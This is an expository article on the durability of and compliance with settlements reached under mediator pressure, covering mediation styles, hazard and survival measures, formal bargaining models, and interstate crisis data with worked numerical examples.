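# Durability and compliance of settlements reached under mediator pressure

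## What mediator pressure is and what a kept agreement is

In mediation, an outsider helps the parties to a dispute negotiate but has no power to decide it for them. Governments use mediation to stop wars, courts refer small claims, custody disputes and commercial suits to it, and neighbourhood centres offer it for disputes between neighbours. Some mediators only host the talks and carry messages. Others press the parties to settle by setting deadlines, repeating their advice until somebody gives way, or using threats and money. This pressure may produce more signed agreements, and scholars of war and of civil courts have both asked whether the parties then keep them.

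UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on international trade law, defines a mediator in its model provisions for investment disputes as a third person "lacking the authority to impose a solution". Judges have that authority, and arbitrators have it because the parties to an arbitration commit beforehand to accept the verdict. Zartman and Touval (1985), in *International Mediation*, use that commitment to distinguish arbitration from mediation. Parties to a mediation make no such commitment, so they can reject every proposal and return to litigation or fighting. Bercovitch and Lee, who study mediation in international conflicts, add that the mediator also has no authority over compliance after a settlement.

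A mediator's proposals are non-binding, but a signed settlement can be binding. UNCITRAL's notes on mediation describe a streamlined procedure for making mediated settlements enforceable, and a claimant in a domestic court can often have a settlement enforced as a contract or a judgment. Two armies that sign a ceasefire have no court officer to enforce it.

Mediator pressure is anything a mediator does, short of imposing terms, to make refusing a settlement harder or worse for a party, from urging and deadlines to threats and rewards. Beardsley (2006) explains in *Politics by Means Other than War* that rewards count as pressure because a party that refuses an agreement loses the aid offered for it, so the offer discourages refusal much as a threat does. Zartman and Touval likewise describe diplomatic sticks as withheld carrots. Their example is the Organization of American States and the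 Inter-American Development Bank telling quarrelling Latin American governments that they would receive no development funds until they had settled.

### Three styles of mediation

Zartman and Touval drew on eight case studies to distinguish three mediator roles: communicator, formulator and manipulator. Most later research on international mediation uses some version of this scheme, usually under the names facilitative, formulative and manipulative.

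A facilitative mediator hosts talks, passes information and helps the parties find their own terms. Theodore Roosevelt, who mediated the 1905 peace talks between Russia and Japan at Portsmouth, New Hampshire, stayed at his holiday home in Oyster Bay for the first week and left the delegations to negotiate. If a tenant sued a landlord for a $1,200 deposit, a facilitative mediator at the courthouse would ask each side what happened and carry offers between two rooms.

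A formulative mediator proposes terms but does not threaten or reward. Martti Ahtisaari, a former president of Finland, did this in the talks between Indonesia and the Free Aceh Movement, a rebel group. Beardsley (2013) writes in *Using the Right Tool for the Job* that Ahtisaari had no means of changing either side's incentives and helped draft an agreement with concessions from both. In the deposit case, the mediator would suggest $800 in two instalments and explain why that seems fair.

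Manipulative mediation changes the parties' incentives with threats or rewards. Beardsley's dissertation describes Colonel Qaddafi's mediation between North and South Yemen in 1972. He reportedly threatened to hold the leaders of both delegations captive if they failed to agree, and offered both sides money if they succeeded. A courthouse mediator can't imprison the parties or pay them, but she might warn the landlord that the judge will hear who was unreasonable, or offer to get his court fees waived if he signs before lunch.

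These styles can overlap within one mediation, as they did at Portsmouth. When the Japanese asked Roosevelt to take a more active part, he proposed a compromise and then got France and Germany to put diplomatic pressure on both sides to accept it. By Beardsley's account, he had held back until then partly because his country was weaker than either belligerent and had little presence in the region. He lacked leverage, the mediator's capacity to reward or punish, and relied on France and Germany for it.

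Zartman and Touval use "leverage" more broadly. For them, a mediator gains it from side payments, such as the economic aid that Henry Kissinger offered to white Rhodesian settlers, from the ability to favor one party, and above all from the parties' own need for a way out. On this view, leverage always comes from the parties. A government that does not want the aid cannot be moved by the threat of losing it, and one that resents coercion can stop accepting the mediator, who then either becomes an intervener or has no role left.

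Zartman and Touval exclude the direct use of force from mediation, and Beardsley's dissertation also limits mediation to non-violent tactics. Yet Richard Holbrooke pushed for the 1995 Dayton Accords on Bosnia while NATO was bombing Serbian positions, and Beardsley treats Dayton as a leading example of heavy-handed mediation. In studies that include such cases, the estimated effect of mediator pressure may include some of the effect of the bombing.

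The research label "manipulative" misleads newcomers because the word suggests trickery in ordinary English. The label does not imply deceit, and Qaddafi's threat, for example, was made openly. Coben uses the everyday sense in *Mediation's dirty little secret*, where he charges that mediators routinely manipulate and deceive people to get settlements. A facilitative mediator could do that as easily as a forceful one. Other authors avoid the confusion by writing of "directive", "power" or "heavy" mediation.

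Those names are not quite interchangeable. Beardsley's dissertation puts suggesting concessions and making substantive proposals under formulation. Bercovitch and Lee put both under their directive strategy, together with ultimatums and promised resources. Keeping the parties at the table is manipulation in Beardsley's list and a procedural matter in theirs. A mediator who merely proposed $800 would therefore count as directive in Bercovitch and Lee's study and as formulative in Beardsley's, so a result about "directive" mediation is only partly a result about threats and rewards. Both lists also place an offer to verify compliance in the most forceful category. Grouping it with ultimatums is awkward because an ultimatum affects the decision to sign, while verification affects what happens afterwards.

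Mediator pressure is also broader than manipulative mediation. Beardsley classes control over timing as formulation rather than manipulation, yet a deadline makes refusal harder even without a threat or reward. Repeating the same advice late into the day can have the same effect. Most pressure in courthouses is probably of this milder kind, whereas studies of wars and crises mainly record threats and money.

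*Cultural Contingencies of Mediation* also applied these categories to computer mediators. In its experiment, 110 participants from the United States and Turkey negotiated a community dispute in pairs in a virtual laboratory. The experiment randomly assigned each pair a formulative computer mediator, a manipulative one or none.

### Pressure to enter and pressure to accept

The pressure discussed so far falls on parties already in mediation, but courts and governments also press people to enter it. Frank Sander, the Harvard law professor who did much to bring mediation into American courts, drew the distinction in a line quoted in Limbury's *Compulsory Mediation* (2018): "There is a difference between coercion into mediation and coercion in mediation." Limbury, writing about Australia, where compulsory attendance is common, concludes that a mandatory process does no harm as long as the outcome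 stays voluntary.

Some rules compel parties to attend mediation more strongly than others. Quek (2010), in *Mandatory Mediation*, contrasts statutes that send a whole class of cases to mediation, such as a California provision on contested custody and visitation, with statutes that let a judge refer the cases that seem suitable, as in Florida. Lawyers also distinguish front-end consent, which is consent to take part, from back-end consent, which is consent to the settlement. A party ordered by a court to mediate may have given only back-end consent.

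Scholars disagree about whether pressure to enter mediation can be separated from pressure to settle. Those who think it can argue that an order to try mediation requires only an attempt, and that it delays a party's day in court without removing it. Hedeen (2005), in *Coercion and Self-Determination in Court-Connected Mediation*, gives the principle behind this view, which is that parties may leave even a mandatory programme at any point, with or without a settlement. He concedes in his subtitle, however, that some mediations are more voluntary than others. Critics answer that the order affects everything that follows. Quek cites Sally Engle Merry's argument that expecting an imposed settlement changes the meaning of the session for everyone in it.

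The effect of an order to mediate depends largely on what the parties believe will happen if they leave without settling. If they know that the mediator reports nothing to the judge, they can attend, refuse to settle and lose only a morning. But if they suspect that the judge will hear about a refusal, the pressure to enter mediation becomes pressure to accept an offer.

Governments can be pressured into mediation, much as a court can order litigants into it. Zartman and Touval note that a government may accept mediation it does not want because refusing could damage relations with the would-be mediator. If that mediator is a powerful state, it may also press the government over the terms.

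Pressure to enter mediation and pressure to settle can nevertheless occur separately. A court may order a couple to spend an hour with a mediator who only asks questions, and a couple who came voluntarily may meet a mediator who will not let them leave until they sign. Comparing court-ordered cases with voluntary ones therefore tests pressure to enter, and may reveal almost nothing about pressure from the mediator. Surveys of perceived coercion, meaning a party's own report of having been pushed into the process or the settlement, can also blur the two. If a survey asks only whether a party "felt pressured", a yes could refer to the court order or to the mediator's conduct.

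### Ways to tell whether an agreement held

The signing of an agreement is the easiest event to record, and many studies of mediation measure nothing after it. Bercovitch and Lee use data on 1,583 mediation attempts in 171 conflicts, an average of more than nine per conflict, and count an attempt as successful if it brought a ceasefire, a partial settlement or a full one. Because they score each attempt and not the conflict as a whole, a war with three ceasefires that collapsed within weeks could count as three successes. *Mediation Style and Crisis Outcomes* (Beardsley, Biswas and colleagues, 2006), by contrast, treats formal agreement, the easing of the crisis and the reduction of tension after it as separate outcomes.

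Compliance means doing what the agreement requires. A landlord who agreed to pay a tenant $800 complies if he pays it by the agreed date. This measure is concrete, but it leaves out what the promise was worth. If the mediator got the amount down to $50, the landlord will probably pay on time. A yes-or-no measure also groups a landlord who paid $790 with one who paid nothing. Money that a bailiff had to collect also looks the same in the accounts as money the landlord paid willingly.

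Durability is how long an agreement holds before it breaks down. Algeria's mediation between Iran and Iraq in 1975 shows how far durability can differ from early compliance. Iraq accepted the boundary that Iran wanted in the Shatt al-Arab waterway, and Iran agreed to stop supporting Kurdish separatists in Iraq. The two countries avoided a war that had seemed close, but they were at war by late 1980. The mediation succeeded if measured by signatures or by first-year compliance with the Kurdish clause, but the agreement lasted about five years. Duration also does not show why an agreement lasted, since two armies may keep a bad ceasefire for a decade because they are exhausted.

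Researchers who study wars usually consider a peace agreement to have ended when fighting resumes, since fighting is hard to hide and newspapers report it. But a peace can fail without fighting, for example if one party cancels promised elections or keeps its militia armed. Researchers can also wrongly count an agreement as failed when the same parties fight over something it never covered.

Relitigation, a return to court over a matter the settlement was meant to end, is the equivalent measure for civil disputes. It is easy to track from court files, but the absence of a new claim does not prove compliance. If a landlord never pays and the tenant cannot afford another morning off work, the file shows a closed case and no new claim, just as it would if the landlord had paid in full. Conversely, parents who return to court over custody because their child has started school in another town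 may have fully complied with the first agreement.

Satisfaction is the parties' own judgment of the settlement, and it can reveal things court files don't record, such as a sense of having been cornered. It depends heavily on when the parties are asked. A tenant who leaves the courthouse pleased with the promise of $800 may answer differently once the payment date has passed. Satisfaction is also a poor substitute for the other measures, because people sometimes keep agreements they resent or break ones they liked. Bercovitch and Lee leave it out because, they say, their method cannot measure it, and Quek's survey of court programmes treats satisfaction, compliance and later disputing as separate matters.

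### Hazard and survival

The number of failed agreements a researcher counts also depends on how long they wait, and two statistical measures account for this. The survival function is the share of agreements still intact after a given time. The hazard rate is the chance that an agreement fails in a given period if it has lasted until then.

If 20 of 100 agreements fail in the first year and 16 fail in the second, the hazard is 20% in both years, because only 80 agreements were left to fail in the second. The number of failures drops only because fewer agreements remain. Survival falls from 100% to 80% and then to 64%.

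Rodríguez, in *Discrete Time Models*, gives the general formulas. Write $f_j$ for the chance that an agreement fails in year $j$, and $S_j$ for the chance that it lasts at least until year $j$ begins. The hazard is then

$$\lambda_j = \frac{f_j}{S_j},$$

which for the second year is 0.16 / 0.80 = 0.20. An agreement that reaches year three must have got through year one and then through year two, so the survival function is a product:

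$$S_3 = (1-\lambda_1)(1-\lambda_2) = 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64.$$

Groups of agreements with the same survival rate at a single date can have very different histories. Suppose that in a second group of 100 agreements, only 4 fail in the first year and 32 in the second.

| Group | Year | Intact at start | Fail during year | Hazard | Survival at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1 | 100 | 20 | 20% | 80% |
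| Steady | 2 | 80 | 16 | 20% | 64% |
| Late-failing | 1 | 100 | 4 | 4% | 96% |
| Late-failing | 2 | 96 | 32 | 33% | 64% |

After two years, 64% of the agreements in each group still hold. The late-failing group looks much better after one year, but the steady group has better prospects for a third. This difference matters for mediator pressure because one proposed cause of failure is that a mediator's threats and rewards fade with time, which would produce something like the late-failing pattern.

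Studies of peace agreements often report an effect as a multiplier on the hazard. Rodríguez shows that if the multiplier is constant over time, as is usually assumed, the new survival share is the old one raised to the power of the multiplier. If pressure doubled the hazard in the steady group, two-year survival would be 0.64 squared, or about 41%. The chance of failure within each year would rise from 20% to 36%, rather than to 40%, because agreements that have already failed are no longer at risk.

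A constant multiplier fits badly when pressure protects an agreement at first and weakens it later. The two effects can average out to a figure near one, which a reader could easily mistake for no effect. Rodríguez addresses this by letting the effect vary with time, which requires enough agreements, observed for long enough, to estimate it separately for the early and late years.

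## Why a settlement signed under pressure might fail

A party may break an agreement it signed under pressure for four reasons. The mediator may have stopped paying or threatening, or the parties may have learned something about each other that did not come out in the talks. The other two problems exist from the start: a party may never have felt bound by terms it did not choose, or may never have had the means to carry them out. These causes can operate together, but they call for different remedies.

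### Incentives that end with the mediator's attention

Suppose A and B dispute a stake worth 100. A expects to come out of a fight with 55 after losses, and B expects 50. Together they want at least 105, so no split of the 100 satisfies both.

A mediator now offers aid worth 10, shared equally, for as long as the peace lasts. A takes 52 of the stake and B takes 48, and the aid raises their totals to 57 and 53. Each side expects more from this deal than from fighting, so both sign. Then a new government takes office in the mediator's country and the aid stops.

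| | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected from fighting | 55 | 50 | 105 |
| Settlement with aid | 57 | 53 | 110 |
| Settlement after the aid ends | 52 | 48 | 100 |

Both sides now prefer to fight, although the text they signed has not changed. The agreement would probably fail even before the aid ran out. If the mediator cut both sides' aid at the same pace, A would prefer war once its aid fell below 3, while B would still prefer the agreement. Agreements secured by threats have the same weakness. If the mediator threatened to inflict a loss of 5 on any side that refused, refusing would be worth only 50 to A and 45 to B, so both would prefer the 52–48 split until the threat lapsed.

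Beardsley (2008), in *Agreement without peace*, calls these incentives artificial and adds that the combatants' demands also change. If A rebuilds its army during the peace and comes to expect 58 from a fight, even the full aid package is too small. Beardsley argues that having several forceful mediators makes the problem worse because they have to coordinate after the signing as well as before it. Mediators may also leave too early. The HD Centre, a Swiss organisation that mediates in armed conflicts, reports in *It ain't over 'til it's over* a common criticism that mediators focus on getting a deal and getting out.

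Beardsley's main example is Rwanda. Outside governments pushed hard for the Arusha Accords of 1993 and promised a peacekeeping force to guarantee them. Their involvement waned after the signing, and the force arrived late and weaker than expected. Hutu extremist militias, whom the negotiators had deliberately left out, took advantage of this to establish their dominance before the genocide of 1994. The case fits Beardsley's argument, but it also fits the explanation that the pressure was acceptable and the broken promise of peacekeepers did the damage.

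Continued aid could save the agreement between A and B. A total of slightly more than 5 would be enough if about 3 went to A and about 2 to B. Peacekeepers can also help by keeping up outside pressure after the signing, although Beardsley warns that it is hard to find governments willing to pay for them indefinitely.

The settlement could also hold if the two sides corrected their beliefs about their chances of winning. Suppose that a fight costs each side 10 and that the winner takes the whole stake of 100. If A expects to get 55 from fighting, it must think it has a 65% chance of winning. If B expects 50, it must think it has a 60% chance. These add up to 125%, so at least one side is overconfident. If A's estimate fell below 62% and B's below 58%, both would prefer the 52–48 split to fighting, even without any aid.

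The last is a higher cost of fighting. If each side expected to lose 15 instead of 10, war would be worth 50 to A and 45 to B, and the agreement would hold. Pechenkina (2020), in *Third-Party Pressure for Peace*, uses this reasoning to explain why different kinds of pressure might have different effects. She argues that outside pressure leaves at least one side unhappy with the terms, but that crippling pressure also raises the cost of another war, so an unhappy side would rather renegotiate than fight. In her data on ceasefires from 1914 to 2001, diplomatic pressure was associated with breakdown and military pressure with longer peace, while economic pressure had no long-run effect.

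### Talks cut short

Fighting and bargaining both give the parties evidence about each other's limits. When a side loses a town or walks out over proposed terms, its position becomes easier to judge. A mediator who forces an early signature cuts this learning short while the parties' estimates of those limits are still far apart.

The parties may then remain overconfident, as A and B were above. They may also sign terms that don't fit their real strength. Suppose A's true chance of winning is 70%, so a fight is worth 60 to A and only 20 to B. A lasting split would have to give A at least 60. A underrates itself and accepts 57, with the aid. When it discovers its mistake, it loses interest in the agreement, even if the aid never stops.

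Werner and Yuen (2005) argue in *Making and Keeping Peace* that getting the terms right may matter more than any rewards and penalties written into the agreement. They found that "unnatural" ceasefires, those that third-party pressure brought about, were significantly more likely to fail. Ceasefires lasted longer after wars with consistent battle outcomes, which made the right terms easier to see. The first finding doesn't show that unfinished bargaining was the cause, since fading incentives would also make these ceasefires fail more often. The second is better evidence for unfinished bargaining because it concerns what the parties had learned from the fighting.

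In a courthouse mediation, a tenant might accept $500 to settle her claim for a $1,200 deposit because the mediator wants the case closed before lunch. If she learns a week later that judges in that court usually award the full deposit to tenants with dated photographs, which she has, she will have good reason to look for a way back to court.

### Managing information without force

If missing information is the obstacle to a settlement, a mediator could address that without making threats. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) proves that, in a simple model of conflict, such a mediator prevents as many wars as an arbitrator with enforcement power.

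Two players contest a pie of size 1, and war shrinks it to $\theta$. Each player is strong with probability $q$ and weak otherwise, and only that player knows which. If equally matched players fight, each expects half of what is left, while a strong player fighting a weak one expects a larger share $p$. When $p\theta$ exceeds one half, a strong player who knows the opponent is weak would reject an equal split. Weak players therefore gain by posing as strong.

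In an example of the result, the pie is worth 100 and war shrinks it to 70. A strong player takes all 70 from a weak one, and each player is equally likely to be strong or weak.

The arbitrator takes a private report of strength from each player. If the reports differ, the player claiming to be strong gets 62.5. If they match, the ruling is 50–50, except that when both claim to be strong, the arbitrator quits half the time and they fight. Because of that risk, a weak player gains nothing by lying and averages 43.75 either way. Two strong players meet in a quarter of cases, so one case in eight ends in war.

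A mediator can't impose 62.5, since a strong player who knows the opponent is weak will fight for 70. So when the reports differ, the mediator proposes 70 for the strong player five times out of eight and an even split the other three times. This averages 62.5. A strong player who hears a proposal of 50 can't tell whether the opponent is weak or is another strong player. The odds are three to four, so fighting is worth

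$$\tfrac{3}{7}\times 70+\tfrac{4}{7}\times 35=50,$$

which is exactly the offer. The strong player accepts, and war again follows in one case out of eight. With the same numbers, the best honest outcome of direct talks would bring war in one case out of five, because weak players have more reason to hide their weakness from an opponent than from a discreet mediator.

The mediator must keep secrets and be able to commit to quitting. A mediator who seeks a signature in every case can't make that commitment, and Hörner and colleagues concede that without it mediation may do no better than direct talks.

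The model ends when the players accept or fight, so we can learn little from it about durability. It also gives some reason to worry, because a strong player accepts 50 only while it doesn't know that its opponent is weak. If it finds out a year later, it can expect 70 from fighting, and the mediator has only postponed the problem by keeping the secret.

Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020), in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, tested the scheme in an experiment with a computer as the mediator. Subjects admitted weakness more readily to the computer than to an opponent, as the theory predicts, but they reached peace no more often than subjects who talked directly. Part of the reason is that if any players lie, a strong player does better by rejecting some of the even splits.

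*When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute* (Fey and Ramsay 2010) reaches the opposite conclusion from a different assumption, that each side's secret is what fighting would cost it, not how likely it is to win. In the paper's worked example, a country with high costs gets a better offer by pretending that its costs are low. It has the same reason to lie to a mediator whose words will affect the offer, so a mediator with no outside source of information adds nothing. Fey and Ramsay also reanalysed data on 688 interstate disputes and found that mediators who only passed on information, without such a source, had no significant effect on whether a dispute ended. On their account, a purely facilitative mediator may pose little risk to an agreement because she has little effect on it.

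### Terms a party did not choose

People may also keep a promise less faithfully if they did not make it freely. The usual psychological basis for this idea is Herbert Kelman's work on how deep and lasting the effects of influence are. *Interests, Relationships, Identities* (Kelman, 2006) distinguishes three ways of accepting influence. In what Kelman calls compliance, a person goes along to gain a reward or approval, or to avoid a punishment. In identification, the person goes along to maintain a relationship they value. In internalisation, the person accepts the position because it fits their own values.

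Kelman uses "compliance" to describe why a person acts, whereas complying with a settlement means doing what it requires. A landlord who pays on time for fear of a bailiff complies in both senses, while one who pays because he thinks the settlement fair has internalised it. Behaviour based on compliance in Kelman's sense lasts only while the person exerting the influence can observe it, so the difference between the landlords appears when nobody is checking.

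He tested this in an experiment published in 1958. Black college freshmen heard one of four taped interviews about the 1954 Supreme Court decision on school segregation. One speaker appeared to control things the students wanted, another was attractive, another was credible, and a control speaker was none of these. The students then filled out three questionnaires, and the speaker would see their answers to only one. Students who heard the powerful speaker showed a change in attitude only on the questionnaire he would see. Those who heard the credible speaker showed it on all three.

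An earlier experiment resembled mediator pressure more closely. Kelman had seventh-graders listen to a message that contradicted their views on comic books, and then write essays. Students given strong instructions and an attractive reward for agreeing conformed most in their essays, but students given more freedom changed their private opinions more.

Kelman later applied the distinction to peacemaking. He proposed that threats and bribes produce only compliance, and that an agreement based on the parties' relative power, or on third parties intervening for them, depends on continued surveillance by the parties, outside powers and international organisations. He thought such agreements could still end a destructive conflict and, if the process was fair, prepare the way for a better relationship.

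The experiments measured students' opinions on matters where they had no signed agreement or debt, so the results apply to governments and debtors only by analogy. Courts weaken that analogy. In Kelman's theory, compliance produced by pressure lasts only under surveillance, which courts provide. A landlord who resents his settlement will probably still pay if he expects a bailiff to enforce it.

Resentment may still matter in court if the party can challenge the settlement itself. *(Re)writing the Rules*, an article on mediated settlements in the United States, describes parties in high-conflict cases who raise contractual defences to delay or avoid complying. Duress is one such defence, and a party whom the mediator pressured can argue it more credibly.

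### Terms a party cannot carry out

Some parties break a settlement because they can't do what it requires. A landlord with $250 a month to spare who agrees to pay $800 in two monthly instalments of $400 will miss the first one, even if he intends to pay. He could have paid four instalments of $200.

A party can become unable to carry out a settlement even if nobody pressured it to sign. *Enforcing Mediation* (2007), an article on international business disputes, gives examples in which an embargo falls on the commodity or the currency of payment loses its value. Pressure makes such failures more likely when the mediator stops asking whether a party can pay after that party agrees. A party desperate to leave may also promise more than it has.

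Political leaders often need people who took no part in the negotiations to cooperate with a settlement. A president may sign away a province and then find that the army won't leave it. Beardsley argues in *The mediation dilemma* that parties may agree, with a mediator's help, to concessions they can't support in the long term.

Pressure can also make terms easier to perform. A mediator who presses the tenant to accept four instalments makes the settlement less likely to fail. The effect of pressure depends on which party the mediator presses and on which terms.

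### Harder cases and marginal settlements

Pressured settlements may fail more often because forceful mediators get the hardest cases, rather than because pressure weakens agreements. A government is more likely to send threats and money to a war that quiet diplomacy has failed to stop, and a courthouse mediator has no need to press parties who are already close to agreement. In *Pain, pressure and political cover*, Beardsley (2010) found that costlier international crises were more likely to attract mediation at all. The same sorting gives facilitative mediators easier cases. The Aceh talks succeeded after the 2004 tsunami and Indonesian military gains had already created momentum for peace, so the agreement's durability may owe more to those events than to the mediator's mild style.

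The bias can also favor powerful mediators. A powerful mediator who cares about her reputation may choose disputes she expects to settle, and her agreements would then make her methods look more effective than they are.

Pechenkina addresses the problem by matching, or comparing ceasefires that are as similar as possible except that outsiders applied pressure in some of them. Her results held after matching. But matching can only account for characteristics that the researcher has recorded, and these rarely include a mediator's private sense that one side is about to walk out.

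Pressure can also lower the average durability of settlements without damaging any of them. In the study by Beardsley and colleagues, manipulation had the strongest effect of the three mediation styles on reaching formal agreement. Some of the extra agreements are marginal settlements, which the parties would not have reached without the pressure. Because these parties were close to refusing, their agreements are probably weaker from the start, and including them lowers the average. Whether the pressure did harm in these cases depends on what would have happened without it, which might have been a trial, a later settlement on better terms, or more war.

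### What pressure can achieve

The argument for pressure is that some disputes would not settle without it. Beardsley argues that parties to intractable conflicts often find the current violence more tolerable than the risks of making concessions, and may need outsiders to change that calculation. He attributes the failure of Kofi Annan's attempted ceasefire in Syria partly to the lack of any credible threat to punish President Assad. Earlier mediators in Bosnia lacked leverage and failed to stop the killing that the Dayton Accords ended. Bosnia still faced a real risk of renewed ethnic conflict when Beardsley wrote in 2013, but he thought the intervention may very well have been worth that risk. His rule of thumb is to reserve leverage for ongoing or imminent mass bloodshed, and otherwise to wait for an agreement that the parties can sustain themselves.

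Delaying a war is valuable even if the agreement later fails. If aid to A and B prevents war for two years, a leader may retire in that time, or an overconfident general may lower his estimate of his side's chances. But *Committing to Bargain* (Danneman, 2013) points out that disputants can build up their fighting capacity during talks, especially under a ceasefire, and may ask for talks with no intention of bargaining.

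Pressure can also give a leader political cover, because he can blame the mediator for an unpopular concession or cite her advice as proof that compromise was prudent. Beardsley's study of crises since the First World War found mediation more likely where leaders would be penalized at home for seeking peace. This is evidence about why leaders accept mediators, but it doesn't show that the agreements last. It does complicate Kelman's argument, since a leader may find it easier to defend terms the public believes an outsider imposed than terms he chose.

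Pressure may matter most when the parties distrust each other. Horne (2013), in *Conflict and Third Party Mediation*, argues that after a long war the two sides know each other's strength fairly well but hold back because each fears the other won't cooperate. In his formal model, a mediator with enough enforcement power can then bring about a peace the parties could not have reached alone, but that peace is sometimes less likely to last.

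### When the failures should come

The explanations imply different patterns in the timing of failures.

| Explanation | When agreements should fail | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Fading incentives | Rarely at first, then more often as aid, threats or troops are withdrawn | Failures that follow the mediator's departure, whatever the age of the agreement |
| Talks cut short | Early, or soon after an event that reveals real strength | A party demanding new terms after a military test or new evidence |
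| Weak obligation | When monitoring lapses or performance first becomes costly | Partial or late performance, and legal challenges to the settlement |
| Unworkable terms | On due dates, or after a shock to a party's means | Defaults by parties whose means were already too small on the day of signing |
| Harder cases | At a high rate from the start | Similar failure rates in equally hard cases without pressure |

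The hazard rate of a group of agreements, meaning the share of surviving agreements that fail each year, can decline over time even when no single agreement becomes safer. If half of 100 agreements are frail and fail at 40% a year, while the other half fail at 5%, the group's hazard rate is 22.5% in the first year, about 18.5% in the second and 15% in the third, because most of the early failures are frail agreements. That decline could hide the late rise that fading incentives should cause. To tell whether agreements failed because incentives faded or because the cases were harder, researchers therefore need both the date the pressure ended and the date the agreement failed.

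## Mediator pressure and later violence in interstate crises

Disputes between states offer the longest record for testing whether pressured agreements last. Most researchers get this record from the International Crisis Behavior project, a database of crises since 1918 that Jonathan Wilkenfeld and Michael Brecher co-directed for decades. A dispute enters the database when it sharply raises the chance of fighting between states, even if no fighting follows. Beardsley, Wilkenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Management in the Early Stages of International Crisis*, counted 300 crises between 1963 and 2019.

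The project treats tension as reduced if the main adversaries have no new crisis with each other in the next five years. By that measure, even the 1975 accord between Iran and Iraq could count as a success, because their war began five and a half years later.

### More agreements under pressure

*Mediating International Crises* (Wilkenfeld, Asal and colleagues, 2003) combined historical data with experiments on human subjects. In the historical data, mediated crises more often ended in compromise and in agreement, and tended towards a long-term reduction in tension. In the experiments, mediation was again associated with agreement, and negotiators with a mediator finished sooner and were more satisfied with the outcome. A manipulative style of mediation was more likely than a purely facilitative one to bring a favorable outcome.

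The experiments remove one weakness of the historical data. Governments choose whether to accept a mediator in a real crisis, whereas researchers can decide which negotiators in an experiment get one. But the subjects never have to keep the agreement after the session ends, so the results only cover reaching a deal.

Three years later, Beardsley, Wilkenfeld and colleagues compared the effects of the three mediation styles on three outcomes in crises from 1918 to 2001. Manipulation did the most to raise the chance of a formal agreement and to end the crisis. Facilitation did the most to improve the prospects of a lasting reduction in tension. The researchers concluded that mediators should use a balance of styles.

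This is only a ranking, so facilitation could come first on lasting calm even if manipulation also helped, but by less. The measures also differ in how much judgment they require. It is easy to check whether two governments signed a formal agreement, but to say that a mediator helped end a crisis, a coder has to guess how it would have gone without the mediator. Coders may credit a great power's threat more readily than three weeks of carrying messages, because the threat is hard to miss in the archives.

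The result on tension could mean that a mediator's threats and rewards wear off, but it could equally mean that facilitators had easier cases or that manipulation added many marginal settlements.

### Comparing agreements and comparing crises

Werner and Yuen found that "unnatural" ceasefires, those reached under outside pressure, fail more often, but they studied wars, which are fewer and bloodier than crises. Their finding is also limited as evidence about mediators, because outside pressure can come from a great power that threatens both armies without hosting talks. Outsiders have also prompted peace talks much more often since 1945 than before, so a study that spans both periods has to separate the effect of pressure from other changes over time.

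Werner and Yuen also compare ceasefires with other ceasefires. This matters because pressure can lower the average durability of agreements and still leave more enemies at peace. Suppose 100 crises, left alone, produce 40 agreements, 32 of which hold for five years. Of the 60 crises without an agreement, 24 also stay peaceful. Now suppose a forceful mediator obtains 30 more agreements in the same 100 crises, and 18 of these hold.

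| | Without pressure | With pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements | 40 | 70 |
| Agreements that hold for five years | 32 (80%) | 50 (71%) |
| Crises without agreement that stay quiet | 24 of 60 | 12 of 30 |
| All crises that stay quiet | 56 of 100 | 62 of 100 |

The 30 marginal settlements are weaker than the other 40 agreements but stronger than no agreement. Pressure is therefore associated with failure when researchers compare agreements, and with peace when they compare crises.

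The long-term gain from mediator pressure depends on whether crises that end in an agreement recur less often than those that don't. According to Beardsley's 2011 book *The Mediation Dilemma*, nearly half of the crises since 1918 ended in some sort of agreement, and 52% of those recurred, against 50% of the crises that ended without one. If settlements that would not have happened without a mediator do no better than that, pressing the parties to sign may gain very little in the long run. These raw figures can mislead, though, because enemies may be more likely to negotiate an agreement when their quarrel is serious.

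### The claim that the benefit wears off

In a 2008 article on crises from 1918 to 2001, Beardsley concluded that mediation helps the parties find terms in the short run but leaves them with a more fragile agreement in the long run. He offered this as a way to reconcile earlier studies that had disagreed about whether mediation works. Scholars would see a success soon after the signing but might see a failure years later.

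The 2008 claim concerns mediation in general. It depends on comparing the mediated agreement with the one the same parties would have reached without a mediator. Nobody can observe that second agreement, and in many crises there might never have been one.

In *The Mediation Dilemma*, Beardsley estimates that the benefits of mediation last about four and a half years, after which the conflict may resurface, perhaps more violently than before. In a comparison covering ten years, 34% of mediated conflicts relapsed, against 21% of unmediated ones. Those figures don't adjust for differences between mediated and unmediated conflicts, and the 13-point gap could come entirely from mediators being called to the worse ones.

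In the book's advice to policymakers, Beardsley attributes the instability to leverage that weakens over time, rather than to leverage itself. As that leverage weakens, a party becomes more likely to demand new terms. In his 2013 essay, he expects former combatants who signed mainly for a third party's inducements to abandon their agreements more readily than those who signed with fewer inducements.

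Jimmy Carter used heavy American leverage to mediate the 1979 peace treaty between Egypt and Israel, which has held through several changes of government on each side. The United States has given both countries large amounts of aid since then, but the aid may not be why the peace has lasted, because Egypt also recovered the Sinai under the treaty and so had a good reason of its own to comply.

### Why a rising risk can go with more peace

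In 2018 the political scientist Constantin Ruhe redrew Beardsley's results as survival functions, which show the share of adversaries still at peace. Beardsley had examined how mediation changes the hazard, the risk of a new crisis among adversaries that have avoided one so far. Both measures come from the same estimates, but they can give readers opposite impressions.

Researchers often write a model with a changing effect as

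$$h_M(t)=h_0(t)\,e^{\beta_1+\beta_2\ln t},$$

where $h_0(t)$ is the hazard $t$ years after an unmediated crisis and $h_M(t)$ is the hazard after a mediated one. The exponential term is the multiplier that mediation puts on the risk. If $\beta_1$ is negative and $\beta_2$ is positive, mediation lowers the risk at first and the benefit then wears off. The multiplier reaches one, so that the two hazards are equal, at

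$$t^*=e^{-\beta_1/\beta_2}.$$

Suppose that $\beta_1$ is −0.75 and $\beta_2$ is 0.5, which puts the crossing at 4.5 years, close to the point at which Beardsley thinks mediation stops helping. Suppose also that unmediated adversaries face a constant hazard of 10% a year. These values are invented for illustration.

| Years since the crisis | Risk multiplier | Unmediated, still at peace | Mediated, still at peace |
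|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 90% | 97% |
| 4.5 | 1.00 | 64% | 74% |
| 8 | 1.34 | 45% | 49% |
| 10 | 1.49 | 37% | 37% |
| 15 | 1.83 | 22% | 16% |

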